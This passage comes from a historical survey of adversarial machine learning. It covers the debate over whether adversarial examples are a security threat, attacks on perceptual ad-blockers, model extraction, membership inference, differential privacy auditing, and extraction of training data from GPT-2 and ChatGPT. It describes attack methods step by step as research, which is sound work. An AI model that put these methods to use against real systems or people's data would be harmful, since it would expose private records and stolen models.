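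## Security problem or scientific question, 2018 to 2020

Better tests could show whether a model really withstood small changes to its inputs, but researchers still disagreed about why that mattered. The deep learning researchers who reported such changes in 2013 had treated them as a puzzle about neural networks, but many papers on defences called them a security threat. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that the security case was weak.

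The five, who included Goodfellow, came mainly from machine learning. Four worked at Google Brain and one at Princeton. They criticised well over fifty recent papers with nearly identical rules, in which the attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it by no more than a fixed amount ε. They exempted earlier security research on spam, malware and network intrusion because it had dealt with realistic attackers. For example, they praised a spam filter that coped with deliberately misspelt words, a trick spammers were using at the time.

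### Five constraints on an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by the inputs they can submit. Some have to start from an input they did not choose, while others can build one from scratch.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
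| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | An innocent-sounding advertisement that gives commands to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular payload | Spam, or malware that still works |
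| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the boxing example, a pirate has to get the stream past software that looks for copyrighted material. The pirate can crop the picture, put a large border around it or film a television screen, and doesn't have to hide these changes from the viewers, who will put up with them to see the fight. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person has similar freedom to alter them, as long as the victim remains recognisable.

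The voice assistant example needs extra assumptions. Someone who might become suspicious has to be listening, and the device must not confirm the command aloud.

In "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers had to make changes that people could not detect, and found no compelling case. An attacker who cannot succeed with a subtle change can usually make a larger one or start from a different input, though a subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer or be easier to deny.

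### Stop signs and the test set attack

The examples in the defence papers did not convince Gilmer and colleagues either. The most common was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Anyone wanting to cause a crash can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Another was a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who looked at the image would notice the mismatch, so an ordinary forgery might work better.

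They also pointed out that the usual norms are a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it is a large change by any of these norms.

In their "test set attack", the attacker submits unmodified inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on such inputs. An attacker choosing photographs at random would need about eight attempts on average to find an error in Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 21 for an undefended one.

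Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper gives his view separately. He thought that the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. His own fast gradient attack predictably finds errors in most undefended models, even though those errors make up a tiny fraction of possible images. He wanted designers to weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack by estimating how often attackers would be present. In one comparison, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a sensible way to settle the trade-off, but the share of attackers is hard to estimate before a system is in use.

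Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers to state their motive and choose their work to match it. Those who cared about security should study realistic attackers and name at least one real system that faces them. Others should give a more specific reason for studying small changes to inputs, probably one unrelated to security. They wrote that errors an optimiser finds are still errors and worth removing if possible. Goodfellow added in a footnote that basic research of this kind might help security later.

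### Features that predict well but break easily

Ten months later, a group at MIT that included Mądry made the strongest case for the scientific programme. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. These patterns help predict the label of a new image, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

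They defined a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two labels, written as y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

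A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so its objective favors neither robust nor non-robust features.

To test whether networks really use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrongly labelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a new label for each image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as giving every dog the label "cat".
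3. Change the image slightly so that the network gives it the new label.
4. Train a second network from scratch on the changed images with their new labels.
5. Test the second network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

Under the fixed rule, every training image that looks like a dog to a person is labelled "cat". A network that learned only what people can see would call dogs cats and do very badly on the test. The table shows networks' accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

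| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% of CIFAR-10 right. The last row is the most striking. In that training set the visible features always pointed to the wrong label, yet the network learned enough from the barely visible changes to recognise many ordinary images.

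In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images, without any attacks, produced a substantially robust network. The vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method.

The theory could also explain transfer. If two networks learn the same fragile features, an attack that reverses those features will work on both. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled images. The types that learned most from these images were also the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made using the original network.

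In this argument, robustness is a human preference about which patterns a model should use, and an attacker's motive plays no part. A model that gives up fragile but useful patterns may lose accuracy, which is consistent with the lower accuracy of adversarially trained networks on ordinary images.

### The replies in Distill

The online journal *Distill* invited researchers to respond and published six comments in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reported that no attempt to replicate the experiments had failed. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who both repeated the relabelling experiment, were sceptical at first.

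Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether visible features had leaked into the relabelled images. A small change towards "cat" might slightly strengthen a robust cat feature, and with random labels a network could learn from that faint signal alone. He trained a linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only features that he could show to be robust. After training on the set with random labels, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, more than twice the rate of guessing. After training on the set with the fixed rule, it classified only 6.81% correctly, which is below guessing. Leakage of robust features therefore explains part of the result with random labels, but it does not undermine the result with the fixed rule.

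Another comment showed that a network could learn from wrong labels even when the images were unaltered. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, stopped training a network early, at 63.1% accuracy on the test images. He had it label the training images and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained only on these got 49.7% of the test images right. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carried information about what the first network had learned, as in distillation, where one network learns from another's outputs. In their reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, said that this was much the same as their own hypothesis, since a network could not pass on anything useful if the features behind its labels were useless.

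*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) posed the most serious challenge. Nakkiran designed an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten similar networks on the right one, which should remove any pattern that the networks share. With changes of up to 8/255, his adversarial examples fooled their target 98.6% of the time but fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Examples made with ordinary projected gradient descent fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his own examples, a network trained on them classified 2.5% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack. This also weakens the distillation explanation, since his labels matched a trained network's outputs too.

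Nakkiran then constructed a problem with no fragile features, in which a network has to tell noisy black squares from noisy white ones. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. He trained a network on 10,000 squares, about a tenth of them with the wrong label. Changes of 0.01 made it misclassify almost every test image, because fitting the mislabelled squares had distorted its decision boundary.

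Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs and said they had never meant to deny it, although the title of the original paper had suggested otherwise. The replies do little to weaken the narrower claim that fixing faults such as overfitting will not make networks robust while they still rely on fragile features.

It is less certain how strange these features are to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites experiments in which people saw adversarial images with a choice of labels and, for most of the images, guessed the machine's answer at rates well above chance. Researchers also continued to disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that they arise instead from the way networks pack many features into the same units.

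### Errors in random noise

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued in their *Distill* comment that fragile features were one case of a wider problem, models' reliance on superficial patterns. Gilmer had already made a related argument with three colleagues at Google, including Carlini, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford et al., 2019). They argued that errors so close to ordinary images were unsurprising, given how often networks fail on images with random noise.

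A linear classifier shows the connection. Suppose that an attacker or a camera adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. The nearest error then lies at a distance of exactly

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

which is the expression for the certified radius in randomised smoothing, with μ standing for 1 − p.

If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is more than twenty times farther away, at 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. In three dimensions, the same noise would move a typical copy only about 0.17. The large gap comes from the number of pixels, as did the attacker's advantage in Goodfellow's linear argument.

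Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured several of them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the nearest error they could find was at roughly the distance the linear formula predicted. They also used a theorem showing that, for any classifier, the median distance from a noisy image to an error is at most the value given by the same formula. The theorem does not cover the original, clean image, so the argument about clean images depends on the measurements.

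The result gave researchers a simple check on defences, because adding noise and counting errors is far easier than finding the worst change to an image. Several published defences that relied on gradient masking did no better in noise than an undefended network, which their inventors could have discovered before publishing. But the check can mislead, because a robust model can fail it. Mądry's MNIST network withstood small attacks without improving in noise.

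Ford and colleagues found that training a network against small attacks also improved its accuracy on noisy and blurred images. It did much worse on images with severely altered contrast, where its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. The team concluded that a model that makes errors on randomly corrupted images is already insecure, and that researchers studying corruption and those studying attacks were working on essentially the same problem. This conclusion strengthens the scientific case for studying small changes, but makes such changes look less like a distinct security threat.

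### Necessary but not sufficient

A common security answer to Gilmer's criticism is that robustness to small changes is necessary even if it is not enough. Carlini and his co-authors came close to this in their 2019 guidelines when they defended the norm limit as a minimum test. The logic is simple. If an attacker can make any change in a set S, and S includes every change smaller than ε, then

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y).

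A model that fails against the small changes must therefore fail against this attacker as well.

Withstanding attacks within stated limits proves little on its own. Gilmer and colleagues took Mądry's MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its limits, and altered only the background around each digit. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. The researchers also caused errors by drawing a line across the image at a random angle. This took a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the network or its training data.

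Even the claim of necessity depends on the premise that the attacker can make every small change. A pirate who controls every pixel of a video can do this, but a person with a sticker cannot adjust each pixel that a car's camera will record, and the attacker in the 2013 PDF experiments could only add keywords. The designers of a system may also protect it outside the classifier. For example, Apple's face recognition uses a depth map as well as a picture, and a voice assistant could notify its owner whenever it receives a command. The inequality is sound, but whether a real system needs this kind of robustness depends on its threat model.

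### Ad-blockers as a real case

Within months of the 2018 critique, security researchers described a system whose attackers did need to be inconspicuous. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) studied ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. The five researchers, from Stanford and the German security centre CISPA, presented the paper at CCS in 2019.

Most ad-blockers use lists of web addresses and fragments of page code, and publishers keep changing their pages to get around them. A perceptual ad-blocker is meant to end this contest by detecting ads from what the user sees. Adblock Plus was developing one called Sentinel, which searched screenshots for ads. Another, Percival, worked inside the Chromium and Brave browsers.

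Tramèr and colleagues argued that the rules Gilmer's group had called unrealistic fit the contest between ad networks and ad-blockers almost exactly. An ad network has a particular advertisement to show, cannot keep trying others until one gets through, and wants the page to look normal to the user. Because the ad-blocker runs on the user's computer, the ad network can download a copy and study it, which gives it white-box access. It can also prepare its attack in advance, while the ad-blocker has to respond almost instantly.

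They attacked seven detectors and succeeded between 95% and 100% of the time. Percival's network failed on every ad when they changed pixel values by at most 2/255. For screenshots of whole pages, they made a single 99% transparent mask that a publisher could lay over any page to hide its ads from the detector. An ad network that could alter only the ads on the BBC's site succeeded 95% of the time.

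The whole-page detector was the researchers' own imitation of Sentinel, which was not yet public, so this part of the study shows a weakness in the approach rather than in a product. The test was also small, using screenshots from ten news sites with 30 ads in total. Some detectors performed poorly even without an attack, and one missed 21 of 39 ads.

Besides letting advertisements through, the attacks could make the ad-blocker hide harmless content. In one demonstration, a malicious user did this to another person's Facebook post by posting an altered picture. Publishers could also detect who was using an ad-blocker by planting nearly invisible blocks that it mistook for advertisements.

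One of the seven detectors computed short codes from images and compared them with the code of a logo that marks online ads. Small pixel changes did not alter the codes, but Tramèr and colleagues fooled the detector by adding up to three empty rows or columns to the logo. A user would not notice these either, though they are not small changes when measured by a norm. Ad-blocking thus disproves the suspicion that no real attacker needs to be inconspicuous, and supports the complaint that norms measure inconspicuousness poorly.

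### Where the disagreement remained

After this, researchers debating imperceptibility mostly disagreed about how many systems resemble an ad-blocker, a question later put to practitioners. In his 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini gave ad-blocking full marks for new ideas, a real system and a credible threat model, but noted that norm-bounded changes do not matter for malware. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) judged that the 2018 criticism still partly held, but saw a shift towards less restricted and more realistic attacks.

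Researchers also disagreed about whether solving a simplified problem helps with real ones. In 2014 Goodfellow and his co-authors had intended norm-bounded changes as a toy problem, and hoped that a solution would carry over to others. By 2018 the best defences worked by training models directly against the permitted changes, and Gilmer and colleagues saw no sign that the gains carried over to other threat models. The noise experiments support a milder conclusion, since adversarial training helped with noise and blur, which it had not been designed for. Its poor results on contrast show that it is hard to predict where such gains will appear.

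The two motives lead to different ideas of progress. A security researcher wants attacks on a particular system to become harder or more expensive, and can count an alarm or a second sensor as a success even if the classifier remains just as fragile. The relabelling experiments changed what researchers thought networks learn, though they protected no system. Carlini took a similar view of defences in his talk, caring less about whether a defence is robust than whether researchers learn something new from it. By either standard, a slightly higher score under a norm limit is not much of a result on its own. Researchers were still restating the difference between the two motives in 2026.

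## Privacy attacks on trained models as shared ground, 2014 to 2026

Researchers who studied evasion never agreed on which changes to an input a real attacker can make. Those who studied what a trained model reveals about its training data found it easier to agree on a question, whether a particular record was in the training set, because whoever trained the model can check the answer. They took a few years to settle on this question because the first well-known attack addressed a different one.

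### Model inversion and model extraction

Matt Fredrikson and colleagues presented an attack called model inversion at USENIX Security in 2014. They used the output of a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin to infer facts about a patient's genes. A year later, at CCS, three of them reconstructed a recognisable picture of a person from a face recognition model that had learned to identify that person.

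Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, doubted that the warfarin result was a breach of privacy. The link between genes and dose is a scientific fact about all patients, and the attack was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. The face attack worked because each label stood for one person, so an average of that label's photographs resembled that person. When Shokri and colleagues tried the method on a network that classifies aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the resulting images showed no recognisable objects.

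Another early attack copied the model itself. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little this could take when a service returns its confidence along with each label. A logistic regression with weights w and constant β gives an input x the probability p, where

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are usually enough to solve for them. With 650 queries in 70 seconds, the team copied a digit classifier that they had trained in their own account on Amazon's service, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Extraction could take up to 100 times as many queries if a service returned only labels. For this case, the team extended the reverse-engineering method that Lowd and Meek had published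 in 2005.

All five were security researchers and published the paper at USENIX Security, but they described their work as a practical branch of learning theory. That field had long studied how to identify an unknown function by querying it. Later work spread to other fields. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* appeared at ICML in 2024, and cryptographers began working on recovering exact parameters.

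### Shadow models and overfitting

Shokri and colleagues asked whether someone with black-box access can tell if a given record was in a model's training set, a problem they called membership inference. Geneticists already knew a version of it. Homer and colleagues had shown in 2008 that published statistics about a pool of DNA can reveal whether a particular person contributed to it. Membership itself can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they have the disease.

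The attack uses the fact that models tend to behave differently on records they were trained on, often by being more confident. To learn what the difference looks like, the attacker builds imitations of the target, called shadow models:

1. Collect or generate records similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on parts of this collection, keeping track of which records each one used.
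3. Run each shadow model on records it trained on and on others it did not, and mark its outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train a classifier to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs.
5. Query the target with the record in question and pass the output to this classifier.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on models they had trained through Google's and Amazon's services. The last column of the table gives the attack's precision on the Google models, meaning the share of records it labelled as members that were members. Guessing would achieve 50%, because the test used equal numbers of members and non-members.

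| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shopping records, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping records, 20 classes | 100.0% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Shopping records, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Texas hospital stays, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

A large gap between training and test accuracy is a sign of overfitting, meaning the model has learned its training records too closely. The attack failed where there was almost no gap. But overfitting did not fully explain the attack's success. On the shopping data with 100 classes, Amazon's default model had a wider gap than Google's, yet the attack's median precision was 74% against Amazon's model and 94% against Google's.

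Machine learning researchers already wanted to reduce overfitting because it makes predictions worse. In one experiment on the shopping data, penalizing large parameters raised accuracy on new records from 66% to 72% and cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77%. Shokri and colleagues pointed out that privacy research and machine learning research had similar goals here. But a penalty strong enough to make the attack little better than guessing also lowered accuracy on new records to 63%.

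### Membership as a game

The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) turned the question into a game of the kind cryptographers use to define security. A referee trains a model on random records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of those records or a new one from the same source. The attacker, who has access to the model, guesses which it is. The attacker's advantage is the true-positive rate, the share of training records correctly identified, minus the false-positive rate, the share of new records mistaken for training records.

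In this game, nobody has to decide what counts as imperceptible or suspicious. Both kinds of record come from the same source, so the record alone gives no clue to the answer, and any advantage has to come from the model. In many later tests on language models, the two kinds of record did not come from the same source.

Yeom and colleagues, who included Fredrikson, proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible but is not necessary for it. To show that it is not necessary, they designed a malicious training program whose models generalised almost as well as normal ones while revealing exactly who was in the training data. They also tried an attack that labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is low. This attack was much simpler than the one using shadow models and did almost as well with far less computation. They presented the work in 2018 at the IEEE's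 Computer Security Foundations Symposium.

### Why average accuracy misled

For several years, researchers mostly ranked membership attacks by average accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that this was the wrong measure for privacy. They compared two imaginary attacks that both have an average accuracy of 50.05%. The first exposes 0.1% of users by identifying them with certainty, and guesses at random about the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time about every user, which exposes no one.

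The simple loss attack had a similar weakness. It was about 60% accurate against a network trained on half of CIFAR-10. But Carlini and colleagues found that of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be in the training set, only 48% were. The attack could reliably recognise only non-members, because an image with a very high loss was almost certainly not in the training set.

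Suppose a hospital's training data covers 10,000 people in a region of one million. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members has an average accuracy of 60%, but it flags 6,000 patients and 396,000 other people, so only 1.5% of those flagged are members. A second attack finds only 2.2% of members but wrongly flags just 0.001% of non-members, the rates Carlini and colleagues' attack achieved on CIFAR-10. It flags 220 patients and about ten other people, so about 96% of those flagged are members.

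They therefore proposed measuring the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Security researchers have long judged detectors this way, as in the 2013 tests on PDF files, because a detector that raises too many false alarms is useless. The new measure changed the ranking of earlier attacks. An attack by Long and colleagues that made confident guesses only about unusual records had looked weak on average accuracy, but it beat most of the others on the new measure.

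| Attack on a CIFAR-10 network | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 63.8% | 8.4% |

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The attack in the last row takes into account that some records are easier than others. A clear photograph of a ship gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so a low loss means little. For an unusual photograph, a low loss is strong evidence of membership. The attack measures this separately for each record:

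1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the record in their training data and half without it. The main experiments used 256.
2. Note each shadow model's confidence p in the record's correct label, and convert it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a normal distribution.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of φ for the models that saw the record, and again for those that did not.
4. Query the target model, convert its confidence in the same way, and calculate

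Λ = (density of φ under the "in" distribution) / (density of φ under the "out" distribution).

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker declares the record a member. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-positive rate finds more members than one based on the true likelihood ratio. The attack only approximates that test, because it uses a single number from the model and assumes normal distributions.

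Suppose the target model gives the correct label 99% confidence, so φ is about 4.6. For an unusual photograph, φ might average 4 in models trained on it and 1 in models not trained on it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Λ is then more than 500. For an easy photograph with averages of 4.6 and 4.4 and the same standard deviation, Λ is about 1, so the same confidence is almost no evidence of whether the photograph was in the training data.

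The attack takes a lot of computation, although a CIFAR-10 model took only six minutes to train. A lighter version uses only shadow models that were not trained on the record, so the attacker can train them in advance. It found at most 20% fewer members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) still treats its measure, performance at low false-positive rates, as the critical test. According to *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026), the 2022 attack remains the state of the art when the attacker has enough shadow models.

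### Differential privacy and private training

Researchers had a mathematical definition of privacy long before these attacks. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues published the idea behind differential privacy in 2006 at the Theory of Cryptography Conference. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

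Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

If M is a training algorithm, its output is the trained model. The smaller ε is, the less one person's record can change the probability of getting any particular model. With ε at 1, including the record can make a given model at most about 2.7 times as likely, and with ε at 8, almost 3,000 times. The term δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails, and is usually less than one divided by the number of records. The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows.

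Machine learning researchers had used the definition for simple models, and a paper on private logistic regression appeared at NIPS in 2009. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, made it practical for neural networks. They changed ordinary training, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a small random batch of records:

1. Calculate the gradient separately for each record in the batch.
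2. Clip any gradient longer than a limit C, shrinking it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise and divide by the batch size.
4. Adjust the parameters using the result.

In symbols, the network moves against the direction

g̃ = (1/L) · ( Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ),

where L is the batch size, gᵢ is the gradient for record i, and σ sets the amount of noise. Clipping keeps any one record from contributing more than C to the sum, and the noise, whose size is proportional to C, hides that contribution.

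Each training step still leaks a little information, and these losses have to be added up. For 10,000 steps with one choice of settings, the best earlier theorem gave a total ε of 9.34. Abadi and colleagues invented a more precise way to add them up, which gave 1.26 for the same training.

Privacy reduced accuracy. Their digit classifier got 98.3% right without privacy, 97% with ε at 8, 95% with ε at 2 and 90% with ε at 0.5. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from about 80% to 73% even with ε at 8. The loss of accuracy remained large in later work. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) cite private CIFAR-10 results of only 60% with ε near 1 and just over 80% with ε near 8, while networks trained without privacy exceed 99%.

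The 2016 paper appeared at CCS, but its authors came from several fields. Martín Abadi had worked mainly on security and programming languages, and Ilya Mironov on cryptography. Brendan McMahan and Goodfellow were machine learning researchers.

### An attack and a proof on one scale

Better accounting had cut the proved ε by a factor of seven without any change to the training, so the true value might be lower still. An attack can test this. In the definition, let S be the set of models that lead the attacker to answer "member". The first probability is then the true-positive rate (TPR) and the second is the false-positive rate (FPR), and rearranging gives

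ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR ).

A proof gives an upper bound on ε, the privacy parameter in differential privacy, and an attack gives a lower bound. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) gives the formula for the lower bound when δ is zero.

The formula also explains why low false-positive rates are informative. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members shows only that ε is at least ln 1.5, or about 0.4. Carlini and colleagues' rates of 8.4% and 0.1% give a lower bound of ln 84, or about 4.4, before allowing for sampling error. The network they attacked had no privacy protection, but if its developer had claimed an ε of 2, the attack would have refuted that.

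Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used this idea in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) to measure how much private training leaks. They planted designed records in the training data, trained the model many times with and without them, and counted how often a test could tell the difference. The number of runs limits how large an ε an audit can prove. If the test is right in all 500 runs with the planted record and all 500 without it, the auditor can be 99% confident only that the true detection rate is at least 98.9% and the false-positive rate is at most 1.1%, so the audit cannot prove that ε is above about 4.5.

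Ordinary poisoning attacks worked badly here because clipping limited the influence of the planted records. Jagielski and colleagues designed records that push the model in the direction where its parameters normally vary least, which makes a small push easier to detect. Their lower bounds on ε were about ten times higher than those of earlier methods and within a factor of about ten of the proved upper bound. A better proof could therefore reduce that upper bound by a factor of about ten at most in those cases. They compared auditing to cryptanalysis, in which researchers attack ciphers to learn how far to trust them. Jagielski wrote the paper with Jonathan Ullman, a theorist of differential privacy, and Alina Oprea, a security researcher, and they published it at NeurIPS.

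Later audits closed most of the remaining gap. Modi and colleagues report lower bounds within about 30% of the proved value under a range of assumptions about the attacker. In the first such results, the attacker could set a record's gradient directly, while in some later ones the attacker needed only a planted image and the final model. Audits can also reveal programming errors, which *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) predicted would become more common as developers with less expertise took up private training.

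In private training, the limits given by attacks and proofs are close together, and both fields accept the definition of privacy. In evasion, an attack gives an upper limit on a classifier's robust accuracy and a certificate gives a lower one, but the two were often far apart. Many researchers also doubted that a bound on the norm of a perturbation described the danger.

Even so, a failed audit can mislead in the same way as a failed evasion attack. Modi and colleagues proposed that designers try to reduce the audited lower bound on ε. They added a filter that removes suspicious records during training, and proved that it does not weaken the original guarantee. Standard audits of the filtered training then found an ε close to zero. The bounds also improved under an adaptive attack, in which they planted records designed to get past the filter. But they acknowledged that either the training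 was more private than the proof showed or current audits missed some leakage.

### Where the papers appeared

The best-known early papers on privacy attacks on trained models came out at security conferences, as did the best-known early paper on private deep learning. By the early 2020s, this work was appearing at both security and machine learning conferences. The reference list of *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) includes auditing papers from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

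Nicholas Carlini's publication record shows the same mixture. Judging by the titles in dblp's bibliography *Nicholas Carlini*, he published eight papers on the privacy of training data at the four main security conferences from 2021 to 2025, and ten at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. His co-authors on these papers included Shokri, Oprea and Papernot. He is too prolific to represent everyone, but his record shows that reviewers in both fields accepted the same kind of work from the same people. Authors kept the same definitions when they moved between the fields. The measure that replaced average accuracy came from security practice, while auditing combined a definition from cryptography with attacks from both fields.

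### Training data in language models

Language models made a more direct attack possible, because they can repeat passages of their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and ten colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and used membership tests to pick out 1,800 passages that it might have memorised. They confirmed that 604 of these were in the training data, and some contained names and contact details. False positives matter here too, since each is a passage the attacker wrongly believes came from the training data. The team included security researchers, such as Oprea and Dawn Song, and language-model researchers, such as Colin Raffel and Tom Brown. dblp lists the paper under USENIX Security.

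Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023; a version was published at ICLR in 2025) that they had obtained more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees. ChatGPT's safety training had therefore not removed the memorised text. The counts from both attacks are minimums, because they include only the passages each attack found, and neither shows what share of the training data a model has memorised.

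Differential privacy protects text less when it occurs many times. If someone's details appear in k records, the guarantee for all of them together is kε rather than ε. With an ε of 1 for each document, a passage copied into eight documents has an ε of 8. Large collections of web text contain many copied passages.

### Membership tests that measured something else

Copies also make membership harder to define, because it is unclear whether a passage counts as a member when a nearly identical one was in the training data. Rando and colleagues point out in *Position* that a model may know much of the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and encyclopaedia articles, without having trained on the books.

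Many tests had a more basic flaw. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers had no random set of records left out of training. Some collected non-members afterwards, for example from text written after the model's training data ended. The members and non-members then differed in age, and often in subject and wording. A program that looked only for recent dates or names could separate them without querying the model.

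Such a test breaks a condition of the game that Yeom and colleagues defined, which is that the record alone must give no clue about whether it was in the training data. Rando and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 that exposed the problem. One, by Das, Zhang and Tramèr, states its result in its title, *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. A high score on such a test is not evidence that the attack detects membership, though the attack might still work on a fair test.

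The likelihood-ratio attack is hard to use on large language models, because it needs many models trained with and without each record, and a single training run can cost millions of dollars. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the standard game as often impractical for this reason. It also warns that cheaper attacks, which do not adjust for how hard each record is, mostly recognise non-members, as the loss attack did on images.

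In a 2026 ICML paper, Rando and colleagues concluded that nobody could properly evaluate membership inference on such models. The main difficulty is access. A developer can still run a fair test by creating random records, adding a randomly chosen half to the training data, and keeping the rest for comparison. An outsider who wants to know whether a company trained on a particular book cannot set up this test after the fact.

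## Theoretical computer scientists and cryptographers join, 2018 to 2026

Privacy researchers could compare attacks with proofs because differential privacy is an exact property that they could prove. From 2018, learning theorists and cryptographers looked for equally exact results about adversarial examples, backdoors and stolen models. They published much of this work at their own conferences, such as COLT (learning theory) and CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT (cryptography).

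### Robust classifiers that are too hard to find

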